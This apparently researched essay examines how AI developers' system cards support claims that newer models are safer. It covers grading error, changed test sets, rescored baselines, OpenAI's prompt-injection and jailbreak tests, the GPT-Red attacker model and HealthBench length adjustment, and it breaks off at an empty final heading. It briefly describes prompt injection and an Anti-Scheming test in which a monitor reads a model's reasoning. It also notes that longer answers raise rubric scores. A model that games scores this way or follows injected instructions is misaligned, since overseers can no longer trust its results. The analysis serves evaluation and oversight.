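# Comparing safety scores between successive AI models' system cards

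## How a system card arrives at a claim of improvement

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes with a new model. It describes the safety tests the developer ran, their results and the safeguards around the model. Cards usually compare the new model with an older one, and many contain improvement claims, which state that the newer model shows a given fault less often than its predecessor. For instance, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra describes the model as "significantly more robust" against jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) than GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier. Such a claim is based on at least two scores, and its reliability depends on how the developer produced them.

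*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* compares publications from four companies, which use different names for these documents. OpenAI and Anthropic issue system cards, Google DeepMind issues a model card and a separate framework report, and Meta issues a "Safety & Preparedness Report". According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company publishes a card with each model release and, on a different schedule, a Risk Report that covers all its models. The Opus 5 card is more than 190 pages long and covers subjects from biological weapons to the model's welfare. Cards also change after publication. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists corrections to published scores, including one from 70.7% to 70.6%.

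Anthropic ran the majority of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house, with contributions from outside testers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also do much of their testing in-house, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The company claiming an improvement has therefore usually run the test itself. Developers also report unfavourable results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests in agent tests of the models evaluated. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as reporting "regressions in jailbreak resistance".

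### How a safety score is made

A score starts with a test set, which is a fixed collection of prompts, conversations or tasks. In a summary of its card for the small model Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) describes a test set of 600 single requests about elections. Half are harmful, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and half are legitimate questions that the model should answer. Another test uses conversations in which a second AI model plays a user who tries over several messages to make Claude break the rules.

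The developer then picks a version of the model and its settings. Training produces many snapshots, as well as a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic tests the final snapshot unless it notes otherwise. Settings include the system prompt (instructions given to the model before the user's message), the tools available to the model and how much reasoning it may do before answering. The amount of reasoning can change a result enough that OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives curves across several levels of reasoning effort, where OpenAI would once have reported a single score.

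The model then responds to each item. Its answers can differ from one run to the next, so a developer may give it each item more than once. For example, Anthropic gave Haiku 5.5 each of 61 harmful coding requests ten times.

A grader, sometimes a person but more often a language model, decides whether each response counts as a failure. A model grader receives the response and a policy that defines what is allowed. Graders make mistakes. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had people check the verdicts of a model that searched answers for factual errors, and they agreed with the model in 75% of cases. OpenAI inspected the disagreements, found that the model tended to catch more errors than the people did, and treated this as a reason to trust it.

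Grading errors can distort a comparison even when they occur at the same rates for both models. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable responses and misses 20% of bad ones. A model with a true failure rate of 10% then scores 12.5%, and one with a true rate of 6% scores 9.5%, so a real gap of four percentage points shrinks to three. Error rates that differ between the models are worse because they can produce a gap where none exists. This can happen, for instance, when the newer model phrases its answers in a way the grader is more likely to pass.

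The last step is to calculate the failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of responses. Many cards report its complement, the safe-response rate, which is the share of responses that the grader finds within policy. OpenAI's cards label it "not_unsafe" and later "safe completion rate". The size of an improvement can depend on whether claims or responses are counted. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main, one of the GPT-5 models, had a 26% lower share of factual claims containing an error than the older GPT-4o, and 44% fewer responses with at least one major error.

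### What a change in the score contains

When a failure rate falls from one card to the next, the fall is a sum:

observed change = real change in the model + change in test set + change in grader or policy + change in settings or safeguards + chance

An improvement claim concerns the first term on the right. The two printed rates reveal only the total.

A developer can report a lower failure rate even when the model has not changed. In an invented example, a developer tests a chatbot on 1,000 prompts and counts 100 failures, a rate of 10%. A year later, it tests the same chatbot, unchanged, under a new name and reports a rate of 6%.

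| What happened between the two tests | Failures per 1,000 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Result in the old card | 100 | |
| The model stayed the same | 100 | 0 |
| The developer replaced 200 prompts with easier ones | 80 | −2.0 points |
| A revised policy allowed 12 answers that used to count as failures | 68 | −1.2 points |
| A new system prompt prevented 5 failures | 63 | −0.5 points |
| The model happened to fail 3 times fewer on this run | 60 | −0.3 points |

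Every step in the table is ordinary practice and can be taken in good faith. How much each step contributes depends somewhat on their order, since removing the hard prompts first leaves fewer failures that a more lenient policy would count as passes.

The same terms can also hide a real improvement. Before testing GPT-5.2 on a set of jailbreak prompts, OpenAI removed every example on which all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had been consistently safe. Such a filter raises the failure rate even if the model's behavior is unchanged. A model that fails 20 of 1,000 prompts has a failure rate of 2%, which rises to 5% if 600 prompts that no model fails are removed. OpenAI also traced some of one GPT-5.2 model's apparent errors in this test to the grader.

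The random error in a measured failure rate shrinks as the number of prompts grows. For a true failure rate p and n independent prompts, the standard error of the measured rate (its typical distance from the true one) is √(p(1−p)/n). At p = 10%, this is 3 percentage points for 100 prompts and about 1 point for 1,000. If an unchanged model with this failure rate were tested on two separate samples of 100 prompts, its measured rate would fall by four points or more about one time in five. With 1,000 prompts in each sample, it would do so fewer than one time in 500. Very low rates depend on very few responses. Haiku 5.5 refused 0.33% of the legitimate election requests and its predecessor refused none, a difference of one request in 300, which Anthropic says is within the margin of error.

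### Comparisons within a card and between cards

The usual remedy is to rerun the baseline. The developer tests the older model again with the new test set, grader and settings, and prints both results in one card. The effects of changing the test set, grader and settings then largely cancel, leaving the real change and chance. In the invented example, the old chatbot would also score about 6% on the new test, so the supposed improvement would disappear. OpenAI did this in its GPT-5 card, comparing gpt-5-thinking with its predecessor o3, and gpt-5-main with GPT-4o.

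Scores printed in two different system cards may not measure the same thing. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that readers should generally not treat scores outside the current table as directly comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change.

Good evidence that these changes matter comes from cases where several organisations report a score for nominally the same model on the same benchmark. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results on AI models and found 181 groups of scores that allow this comparison. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold. The threshold makes no allowance for sampling error, so chance accounts for some of these differences. Differences in settings are hard to trace afterwards because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to rerun the test, such as the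 sampling temperature (which governs how random the answers are) or the maximum response length.

Scores placed in the same table are weaker evidence of improvement than scores from a rerun. Anthropic generally takes figures for other developers' models from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. A row with such figures compares results from separate documents. The older model may also have changed since launch. OpenAI takes its comparison values from the latest versions of earlier models, which can score differently from the launch versions, and its *Deployment safety* page lists an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Readers may therefore find no card that shows whether a new model beats the launch version of its predecessor.

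### The model and the product

A chatbot product runs its model inside system-level safeguards: classifiers that block certain requests or answers, filters, and monitors that look for patterns of misuse. OpenAI tests its models for disallowed content without these safeguards. Anthropic's practice varies. The Opus 5 evaluations include safeguards by default, while the agent tests of Opus 5.5 leave out the additional ones used in production. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, released under stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic chose which to test according to context and labelled each result.

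Whether a newer model scores better than its predecessor can depend on whether the test includes a system prompt. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 1,350 pairs of political requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposing sides, and had another Claude model grade the answers. Through the API, without a system prompt, 41.4% of Sonnet 5.5's answers acknowledged other points of view, compared with 45.7% for the older Sonnet 5. On Anthropic's chat site, where a system prompt directs Claude to engage even-handedly, 60.2% of the newer model's answers did so, compared with 52.9% for Sonnet 5.

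Some improvement claims concern only the safeguards. OpenAI states that the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models. The filter is stricter, and OpenAI says it also creates friction for harmless users. The comparison does not show whether the underlying model became less willing to help an attacker.

### Percentage points and ratios

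A developer can accurately state a single result in several ways. Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of the harmful coding requests and Haiku 4.5 refused 66.6%. The refusal rate rose by 17.7 percentage points, or by 27% of its earlier value. The rate of failure to refuse fell from 33.4% to 15.7%, which a press release could describe as "less than half as many" failures.

Ratios can mislead when the rates are small. "Four times fewer failures" could describe a fall from 40% to 10%, which prevents 300 failures in every 1,000 responses, or a fall from 0.4% to 0.1%, which prevents three. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the second claim would rest on four failures against one, and a few chance failures could erase the difference. Ratios can also make a small decline in safety look large. OpenAI reported a 40% increase in disallowed sexual content for GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of real use, where the rate rose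 from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses. Percentage points can mislead too, because a drop from 0.4% to 0.1% looks trivial but prevents many failures across millions of conversations. Readers need both rates and the number of responses behind them. They can't work out either from a phrase such as "over 5 times fewer factual errors", which OpenAI used to compare gpt-5-thinking with o3.

### Five common weaknesses

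If the test set changes between system cards, the two rates measure performance on different material. Outsiders cannot repeat a test whose prompts are unpublished, and Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes reliance on internal tests and configurations as common across the industry. A company that chooses its own metrics can count the behaviour on which its new model happens to do well, even if every number it publishes is accurate. Saturated benchmarks, on which old and new models both score close to the maximum, can no longer register an improvement. Without confidence intervals, the ranges of true rates compatible with a result given the sample size, the reader cannot tell a small real change from luck.

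## OpenAI's disallowed-content tests, 2025 to 2026

A disallowed-content test measures how often a model fulfils requests that its developer's policies forbid, such as requests for hateful text or help with a crime. OpenAI included one in its system cards for GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). A category such as hate is hard to follow through all six cards because, over those 13 months, OpenAI changed the prompts, the categories, the metric and some of its older models' scores.

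### From the Standard set to the Production Benchmarks

For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI tested its models on two collections of prompts. The older collection, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, had become "relatively saturated". Recent models scored close to perfect on it, so OpenAI could no longer use it to detect small changes in safety. OpenAI said it would soon stop publishing results from the older collection and report only those from the newer one, the Production Benchmarks.

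The same card includes a jailbreak test, for which OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into prompts from its refusal test. On prompts about violence, the safe-response rate was 0.999 for gpt-5-thinking and 0.992 for the older o3. The newer model failed about one-eighth as often, yet OpenAI described the two as generally on par, since failure rates this low can depend on a handful of responses. Before launching GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced this test with one using attacks that adapt over several messages.

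The Production Benchmarks contain conversations modelled on real use of ChatGPT. Like the Standard set, they cover several languages, but most run over several rounds of messages and replies. A language model grades the answers. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models did not handle well. Failure rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use, and the choice of cases may also favour newer models.

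On the harder prompts in the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main handled requests for help with violent and nonviolent crimes better than GPT-4o, but did worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI judged these differences too large to be noise. On the Standard set, it discussed only two small differences, both between gpt-5-thinking and o3 on personal data, and attributed them to chance.

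### Changes to the categories and the metric

By March 2026, OpenAI had dropped the Standard set and broadened the categories. It changed the categories again in May, in the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which covers a model that answers faster than the "thinking" models. OpenAI merged "harassment" with "hate" because the two overlapped, and renamed "violence" to "gore". The old name was misleading because the category covers only graphic or gratuitous content. It excludes violent roleplay, and requests for help with violence belong to "violent illicit behavior".

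Until September, OpenAI used the metric "not_unsafe", which covers only the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its response. The difference may matter little for a chat without tools, but the new metric covers more when a model can send an email or delete a file.

| Change | Card | Effect on comparisons |
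|---|---|---|
| OpenAI takes comparison scores from later versions of older models | All six | An older model's score may differ from its score at launch |
| OpenAI retires the Standard set | Announced with GPT-5, complete by GPT-5.4 Thinking | Scores on harder prompts replace scores near 1 |
| Broader categories replace narrow ones | By GPT-5.4 Thinking | Threatening hate and sexual exploitation lose their own rows |
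| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 receive new scores | GPT-5.5 | Gains and losses since GPT-5.2 change |
| "Harassment" merges with "hate" | GPT-5.5 Instant, then GPT-5.6 | One row replaces two |
| "Violence" becomes "gore" | GPT-5.5 Instant, then GPT-5.6 | OpenAI says only the name changes |
| GPT-5.5 receives new scores | GPT-5.6 | Gains and losses since GPT-5.5 change |
| "Safe completion rate" replaces "not_unsafe" | GPT-6 Astra | Actions count as well as responses |

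### The same model with different scores

OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in March 2026 and again seven weeks later in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Of the 18 scores, 14 had changed. GPT-5.1's score for nonviolent illicit behaviour changed the most, rising from 0.837 to 0.990. Its failure rate on what appears to be the same test fell from 16.3% to 1.0%, although OpenAI had said only that such values "may vary slightly" from those at launch.

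GPT-5.4's scores were the same in both cards. Any change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 therefore depends on which card supplies the GPT-5.2 score:

| Category | GPT-5.2, March card | GPT-5.2, April card | GPT-5.4, both cards | Change by March card | Change by April card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.971 | −0.8 points | −0.4 points |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.923 | 0.993 | 1.000 | +7.7 | +0.7 |
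| Harassment | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.790 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Hate | 0.979 | 0.927 | 0.943 | −3.6 | +1.6 |
| Self-harm | 0.953 | 0.961 | 0.987 | +3.4 | +2.6 |
| Violence (later "gore") | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.831 | −7.8 | −4.6 |
| Sexual | 0.961 | 0.940 | 0.933 | −2.8 | −0.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.991 | 0.948 | 0.966 | −2.5 | +1.8 |

In March, OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.4 had improved significantly on nonviolent illicit behaviour and self-harm. In the revised April figures, the gain on nonviolent illicit behaviour almost disappears, while declines on hate and on sexual content involving minors become gains.

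OpenAI does not explain the new scores. It may have tested later versions of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, or used a different grader or different prompts. A new grader applied to every model would probably have changed some of GPT-5.4's nine scores too.

The scores in the violence category suggest that the prompts changed. Every score in that row in April, and every score in the "gore" row of the GPT-5.6 card in July, matches a whole number of passes out of 65, rounded to three decimals. GPT-5.4's 0.831, for example, is 54 out of 65. The March scores of GPT-5.1 (0.855) and GPT-5.2 (0.909) do not fit 65 prompts, but both fit 55, with 47 and 50 passes. OpenAI may therefore have compared older models' results on one batch of prompts with GPT-5.4's results on a larger one in March, then used the larger batch for all three models in April. This is an inference, because the tables do not give the number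 of prompts and OpenAI may have left some responses out of the count.

OpenAI similarly revised GPT-5.5's scores between April and July. In the GPT-5.6 card, it lowered GPT-5.5's score for violent illicit behaviour from 0.979 to 0.940 and its self-harm score from 0.959 to 0.917, and raised its hate score from 0.868 to 1.000. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.945 on self-harm, which is worse than GPT-5.5's April score but better than its July score. Sol scored 0.982 on hate, about 11 points better than GPT-5.5's April score and about two points worse than its July score.

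Part of the jump in GPT-5.5's hate score probably comes from corrected grading. OpenAI had noted in April that the low score came from requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. Grading them correctly would raise the score without any change in the model.

In the July table, all 24 scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical to those of April. Even the "hate" row, which now supposedly includes harassment, has the same scores as the old hate row: 0.808, 0.927 and 0.943. The three models' harassment scores had been 0.706, 0.810 and 0.790, so adding those prompts would almost certainly have changed the results. OpenAI probably copied the older columns from April, although it does not say so. It may also have kept only the hate prompts when it merged the categories.

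In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns about comparing scores across tables, which it did not do in its March, April and May cards. It repeated the warning in September and added "evaluations" to the list of things that change. The warning is justified, but it also implies that scores within one table are comparable. If OpenAI copied the older columns, the July table combines results from before and after the merger, so GPT-5.4's 0.943 on hate is a poor baseline for Sol's 0.982.

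### The prompt-injection tests

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user's wishes. In March 2026 OpenAI reported two tests of resistance to these attacks, one for connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, and one for function calls, which let a model use outside tools. In July it reported a test of search and function calling that used stronger attacks in largely the same format.

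| Model | Connectors, March | Connectors, April | Connectors, July | Function calls, March | Search and function calling, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.781 | 0.649 | 0.649 | 1.000 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.996 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | | 0.963 | 1.000 | | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 1.000 | | 0.910 |

On the July figures, resistance to connector attacks rose 35 percentage points, from 0.649 for GPT-5.1 to 1.000 for GPT-5.5, and 32 of those points came with GPT-5.2. The rise would be 22 points if measured from GPT-5.1's March score. When it launched in April, GPT-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.4, and its score reached 1.000 only in the July card.

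In March, OpenAI disclosed that it had taken both tests from the same data it used for training, so even a perfect score does not show how well a model resists new kinds of attack. GPT-5.1, for example, resisted every attack in the March function-call test but fewer than half of those in the stronger July test.

In the Astra card, OpenAI dropped "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", saying that recent models had saturated them. The table supports this for connectors. On search and function calling, however, Sol had scored 0.910 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna 0.897, so roughly one attack in ten still succeeded. Astra may have saturated this test, but OpenAI gives no score for it when announcing the change.

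The replacement is GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to invent attacks. OpenAI first published GPT-Red results on 3 August, a month before Astra's release, by adding them to the GPT-5.6 card. The defending model's success rate against attacks hidden in outside content rose from 96.23%, apparently Sol's result, to 99.79% for Astra. Against users who directly try to override a model's instructions, Astra reached 99.99%, which OpenAI calls saturated.

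### Why OpenAI replaces tests, and what readers lose

OpenAI's main argument is that a saturated test no longer helps it measure progress. The search and function-calling results support this. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the connector score rose by only 0.2 points, while the score on the stronger attacks rose by 21 points.

For mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, OpenAI introduced tests with simulated users whose messages depend on the model's earlier replies. Some problems emerge only in long exchanges, so a fixed prompt with a single answer would miss them. The new tests were meant to replace saturated ones, but they left little room for improvement from the start, as GPT-5.4 scored between 0.977 and 0.985 on them in March.

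Faulty grading is another reason to withdraw a test. On 24 April 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) to say that it would drop two tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, until it had better versions. The tests measure whether a monitor can detect certain behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. GPT-5.4 had done worse on both than GPT-5 Thinking, but after reading samples of the results, OpenAI concluded that much of the decline probably came from mismatches between the monitor and the grader of the final answers.

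That explanation is plausible, but readers cannot check it, and later cards will no longer show the decline. The same card also shows how much a change of method can affect results. OpenAI originally reported that monitoring had improved substantially, to near 100%, on the group of tests that includes Anti-Scheming. The revised card, which used a new filtering method, reported a substantial regression for the same model on that group.

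Retiring a test can also make it impossible to check whether a known fault was fixed. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI promised improvements, particularly on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, the two categories in which gpt-5-main had clearly become worse. The 2026 cards have no rows with those names, and a better score on "hate" or "sexual" would not show whether OpenAI had fixed those specific faults. The small decline on function calls in March cannot be followed up either, because the April card reports only the connector test.

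Removing a saturated test also keeps readers from seeing later declines. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 1.000 on extremism. If OpenAI had removed the category as saturated in March, nobody outside the company would have seen GPT-5.5 score 0.925 and Sol 0.962. The scores suggest a set of about 53 prompts, in which case GPT-5.5 failed four. That could be chance, but it is worth a second look.

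Before releasing Astra, OpenAI checked that the model resisted jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Outsiders could make a similar check if OpenAI published results for retired tests, perhaps in an appendix.

### Running old and new tests side by side

A developer can replace a test and preserve a link to earlier results by running both the old and new tests on at least one shared model and publishing both scores. Suppose model A scores 0.90 on the old test and its successor, B, scores 0.98. On the new test, B scores 0.70 and the next model, C, scores 0.85. Readers can then see that the new test is much harder, and that B improved on A and C on B. Without B's score on the new test, they would see 0.98 followed by 0.85, which looks like a decline. The gains of 8 and 15 points still cannot be added together, because they concern different prompts.

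Several shared models are better than one because they show whether the tests rank models in the same order. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, scores fell slightly on the March function-call test but rose from 0.423 to 0.697 on the stronger July test. A single shared model would have shown only that the July test was harder. The three shared models show that the tests differ on whether later models are safer, so no conversion factor can join the scores into one series.

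For the GPT-5 card, OpenAI ran both the Standard set and the Production Benchmarks on the same models. With its August addition to the GPT-5.6 card, Sol has results both on the retired prompt-injection tests and against GPT-Red. Readers can therefore follow progress from GPT-5.1 to Sol on one test and from Sol to Astra on the other.

An overlap works only if the shared model stays the same. GPT-5.5's connector score moved from 0.963 to 1.000 between April and July, so the model would be an unreliable link unless OpenAI identified the version it had tested. The grader must also stay the same, or the developer must regrade the old answers. OpenAI could have measured the effect of merging "hate" and "harassment" by testing one fixed version of GPT-5.5 on the two old categories and the merged one, using the July grader for all three. GPT-5.5 instead has scores of 0.868 for hate and 0.822 for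 harassment in April, and 1.000 for the merged category in July. Readers cannot tell how much of the rise came from the merger, the correction for translation requests or a later version of the model.

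## HealthBench and the effect of adjusting for answer length

HealthBench is OpenAI's public test of how well a model answers health questions. Outsiders can run it, unlike OpenAI's disallowed-content tests. But its scores can support opposite conclusions depending on whether they are adjusted for answer length. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the unadjusted score fell by 8.6 points, while the adjusted score rose by 6.1 points.

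### Rubrics, grader and variants

According to *Introducing HealthBench*, a post on OpenAI's forum, 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to the test, which has 5,000 conversations. In each one, a lay user or a health professional talks to a chatbot, and the model under test writes the next reply. Physicians wrote the rubrics, which list criteria and the points each is worth. In a conversation about a child's fever, for instance, a reply might earn points for asking the child's age and lose points for recommending an unsafe dose.

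According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the rubrics contain 48,000 criteria covering accuracy, completeness, communication, instruction-following and understanding of context. The grading is done by a language model, GPT-4.1. OpenAI found that the model's verdicts agreed with doctors' verdicts about as much as doctors' verdicts agreed with each other.

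The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from a team at the South Korean company NAVER, describes the team's medical model and gives the scoring rule. A reply's score is the sum of the points for every criterion it meets, including negative points, divided by the total positive points available. The model's score is the average over all conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

OpenAI also reports results on three variants. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 of the conversations, chosen because even leading models do poorly on them. HealthBench Professional has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while testing a chat assistant for clinicians, and in about a third of them the physicians were trying to make the assistant fail. It covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's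 Physician Leadership). OpenAI does not explain in the GPT-5.6 card what the third variant, HealthBench Consensus, contains. All eight models in that card score between 94 and 97 on it, so it barely distinguishes them.

### Why longer answers score higher

A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. Suppose a rubric offers 20 points and a short reply earns 12, or 60%. If the model adds two paragraphs on side effects and warning signs, it may earn four more points and score 80%. The extra text lowers the score only if it meets a negative criterion, even if the user would have preferred the short version.

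NAVER's results show this effect. On HealthBench Hard, its model KMed-31B writes answers averaging about 4,100 characters. The Gemma model NAVER started from averages about 2,600, an estimate inferred from its scores. KMed-31B scored 24 points higher on completeness and 3 points lower on communication quality.

NAVER also compared two ways of rewarding a model during training. In one run, a grader checked each rubric criterion separately and the reward was the weighted total. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark. The model trained on separate criteria wrote answers about twice as long and scored higher on HealthBench Hard, at 56.2 against 50.5. Adjusted for length, its score was 3.8 and the other model's was 31.9. NAVER chose the single overall mark for its final training recipe. The longer answers averaged roughly 8,700 characters, and the formula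 takes about 52 points off an answer of that length whatever it contains, so the drop to 3.8 doesn't prove that those answers were bad.

### How the adjustment works

In its May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI announced that it was "now reporting" HealthBench scores adjusted for length. To find the size of the adjustment, it ran several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measured how the score changed with the length of the answers. It then fitted a straight line:

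adjusted score = raw score − rate × (mean length in characters − 2,000) / 500

The adjustment rate is 2.99 points for HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard, 1.47 for Professional and 0.20 for Consensus. Answers of 2,000 characters receive no adjustment, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. Only the final answer counts towards the length, not the model's reasoning.

GPT-5.1 had a raw HealthBench score of 64.2, with answers averaging 4,222 characters. The length adjustment subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above the neutral length of 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. GPT-5.1 therefore lost 13.3 points, which lowered its score to 50.9. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged 1,764 characters, so it gained 1.4 points and rose from 55.6 to 57.0.

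### Opposite trends from the same answers

The table shows the main HealthBench test, with scores from the GPT-5.6 card and, for Astra, the corrected scores from the GPT-6 Astra card.

| Model | Mean length (characters) | Raw score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
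| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

Sol's answers were 58% shorter than GPT-5.1's and met a smaller share of the physicians' criteria, weighted by points. Adjusting for length shifts the comparison by 14.7 points in Sol's favor, turning a raw loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 6.1. Whether Sol's answers are an improvement depends on how much a reader values brevity.

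The direction of the trend also depends on OpenAI's estimate of the rate, and OpenAI gives no margin of error for it in the card. If the rate were below about 1.75 points per 500 characters, GPT-5.1 would still beat Sol. OpenAI's rate for HealthBench is well above that, but its rate for Professional is below it. The HealthBench rate could still be right, since length may affect scores differently on different tests.

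The choice of starting model also matters. GPT-5.1 wrote by far the longest answers and has the lowest adjusted score in the table, so any later model looks better by comparison. Sol's adjusted score is 0.7 points below GPT-5's, and its raw score is 7.5 points below. A developer could truthfully report that the adjusted score has risen six points since GPT-5.1 or that it has barely changed since GPT-5. OpenAI compared Sol with its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.5, and described the result on the main test as flat.

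### Whether the adjustment is fair

OpenAI has good reasons to adjust for length. A developer could raise its raw score by making its model wordier, and unnecessarily long answers are less useful to patients and clinicians. OpenAI also publishes the penalty rates and prints the raw score and mean length beside each adjusted score. Because the formula is linear, readers can recalculate the result at any other rate. The models' prompts don't describe the penalty in detail, so a model cannot shorten its answers to suit the formula during the test.

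In the GPT-5.5 Instant system card, adjusting for answer length made the model's gains over GPT-5.3 Instant look smaller. The gain fell from 3.0 points to 1.8 on HealthBench and from 6.9 to 5.5 on HealthBench Professional. This is evidence against the idea that OpenAI introduced the adjustment because its newer models' raw scores were falling.

Assuming a linear effect of length is crude, though. The first extra paragraph of an answer probably adds more to the score than the tenth, and GPT-5.1's average answer was more than twice the neutral length. The formula also fails for very short answers, since a blank reply that met no criteria would earn 12 points on HealthBench.

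A more practical problem is that OpenAI estimated the adjustment rates from its own models, and other developers' models may gain more or less from length. The adjustment can change which model ranks higher. When NAVER tested models without extended reasoning on HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 had a raw score of 67.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 62.4. After the adjustment, Sol led 59.1 to 57.8.

NAVER's own headline shows how a developer's choice of metric can favour its model. In the report's abstract, NAVER states that KMed-31B has the highest unadjusted score on HealthBench Hard among the models it compared. That is accurate, and the word "unadjusted" is there. An appendix gives the adjusted scores for four of the models, tested without extended reasoning:

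| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 41.9 | 25.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 38.3 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 23.0 | 18.5 |

Adjusting for answer length moves KMed-31B from first place to third. NAVER emphasises the raw score and OpenAI the adjusted one, and each company's own model does better on the score it emphasises. Readers can see this only because both companies also publish the less favourable score.

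An improvement claim is stronger when it holds on both the raw and the length-adjusted scores. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 Instant with a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, and both scores rose on all four tests. On Professional, the raw gain was 15.9 points and the adjusted gain was 15.6, so length made little difference. On the main test, the raw gain was only 1.2 points and the adjusted gain was 3.6, so about two-thirds of the adjusted gain came from shorter answers.

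### The noise ceiling and HealthBench Professional

In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it believes HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for leading models. A noise ceiling is a level beyond which errors in the rubrics and the grading hide any real difference between models. A test can therefore become saturated well below a score of 100. For example, if physicians disagree about what a good answer contains, no reply will satisfy all of their criteria.

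The scores are consistent with this view. Excluding GPT-5.1, every adjusted score on the main test from GPT-5 to Astra lies between 54.0 and 58.3. But the scores would also plateau if the models had stopped improving at this kind of conversation. OpenAI could tell the two explanations apart by having several doctors regrade the same answers and publishing how much the scores vary.

OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress. There, the choice of metric and starting model matters much less:

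| Change on Professional | Raw | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | +13.1 | +14.3 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol | +16.1 | +20.9 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.9 | +8.7 |

This is much better evidence that OpenAI's models have improved at answering health questions, at least those that clinicians ask. It is weaker evidence of improvement for the lay users in the main test.

OpenAI recommends HealthBench Professional, the variant on which its own models have gained the most. It says gains on Professional have been much better at predicting gains on other held-out tests, whose items it did not use in training. Outsiders can't check this because those tests are internal. OpenAI has continued to publish the older variants, so readers who disagree with the recommendation can still follow the main series. It did not continue publishing its saturated disallowed-content tests when it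 replaced them.

Professional is also a smaller test, so chance affects its scores more, and OpenAI gives no confidence intervals with them. If scores on individual conversations had a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of a model's average would be about 1.3 points on Professional and 0.4 on the main test. On that assumption, Sol's 8.7-point gain over GPT-5.5 on Professional is far too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the 0.4-point gain OpenAI reports on the main test.

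### Recomputed and corrected scores

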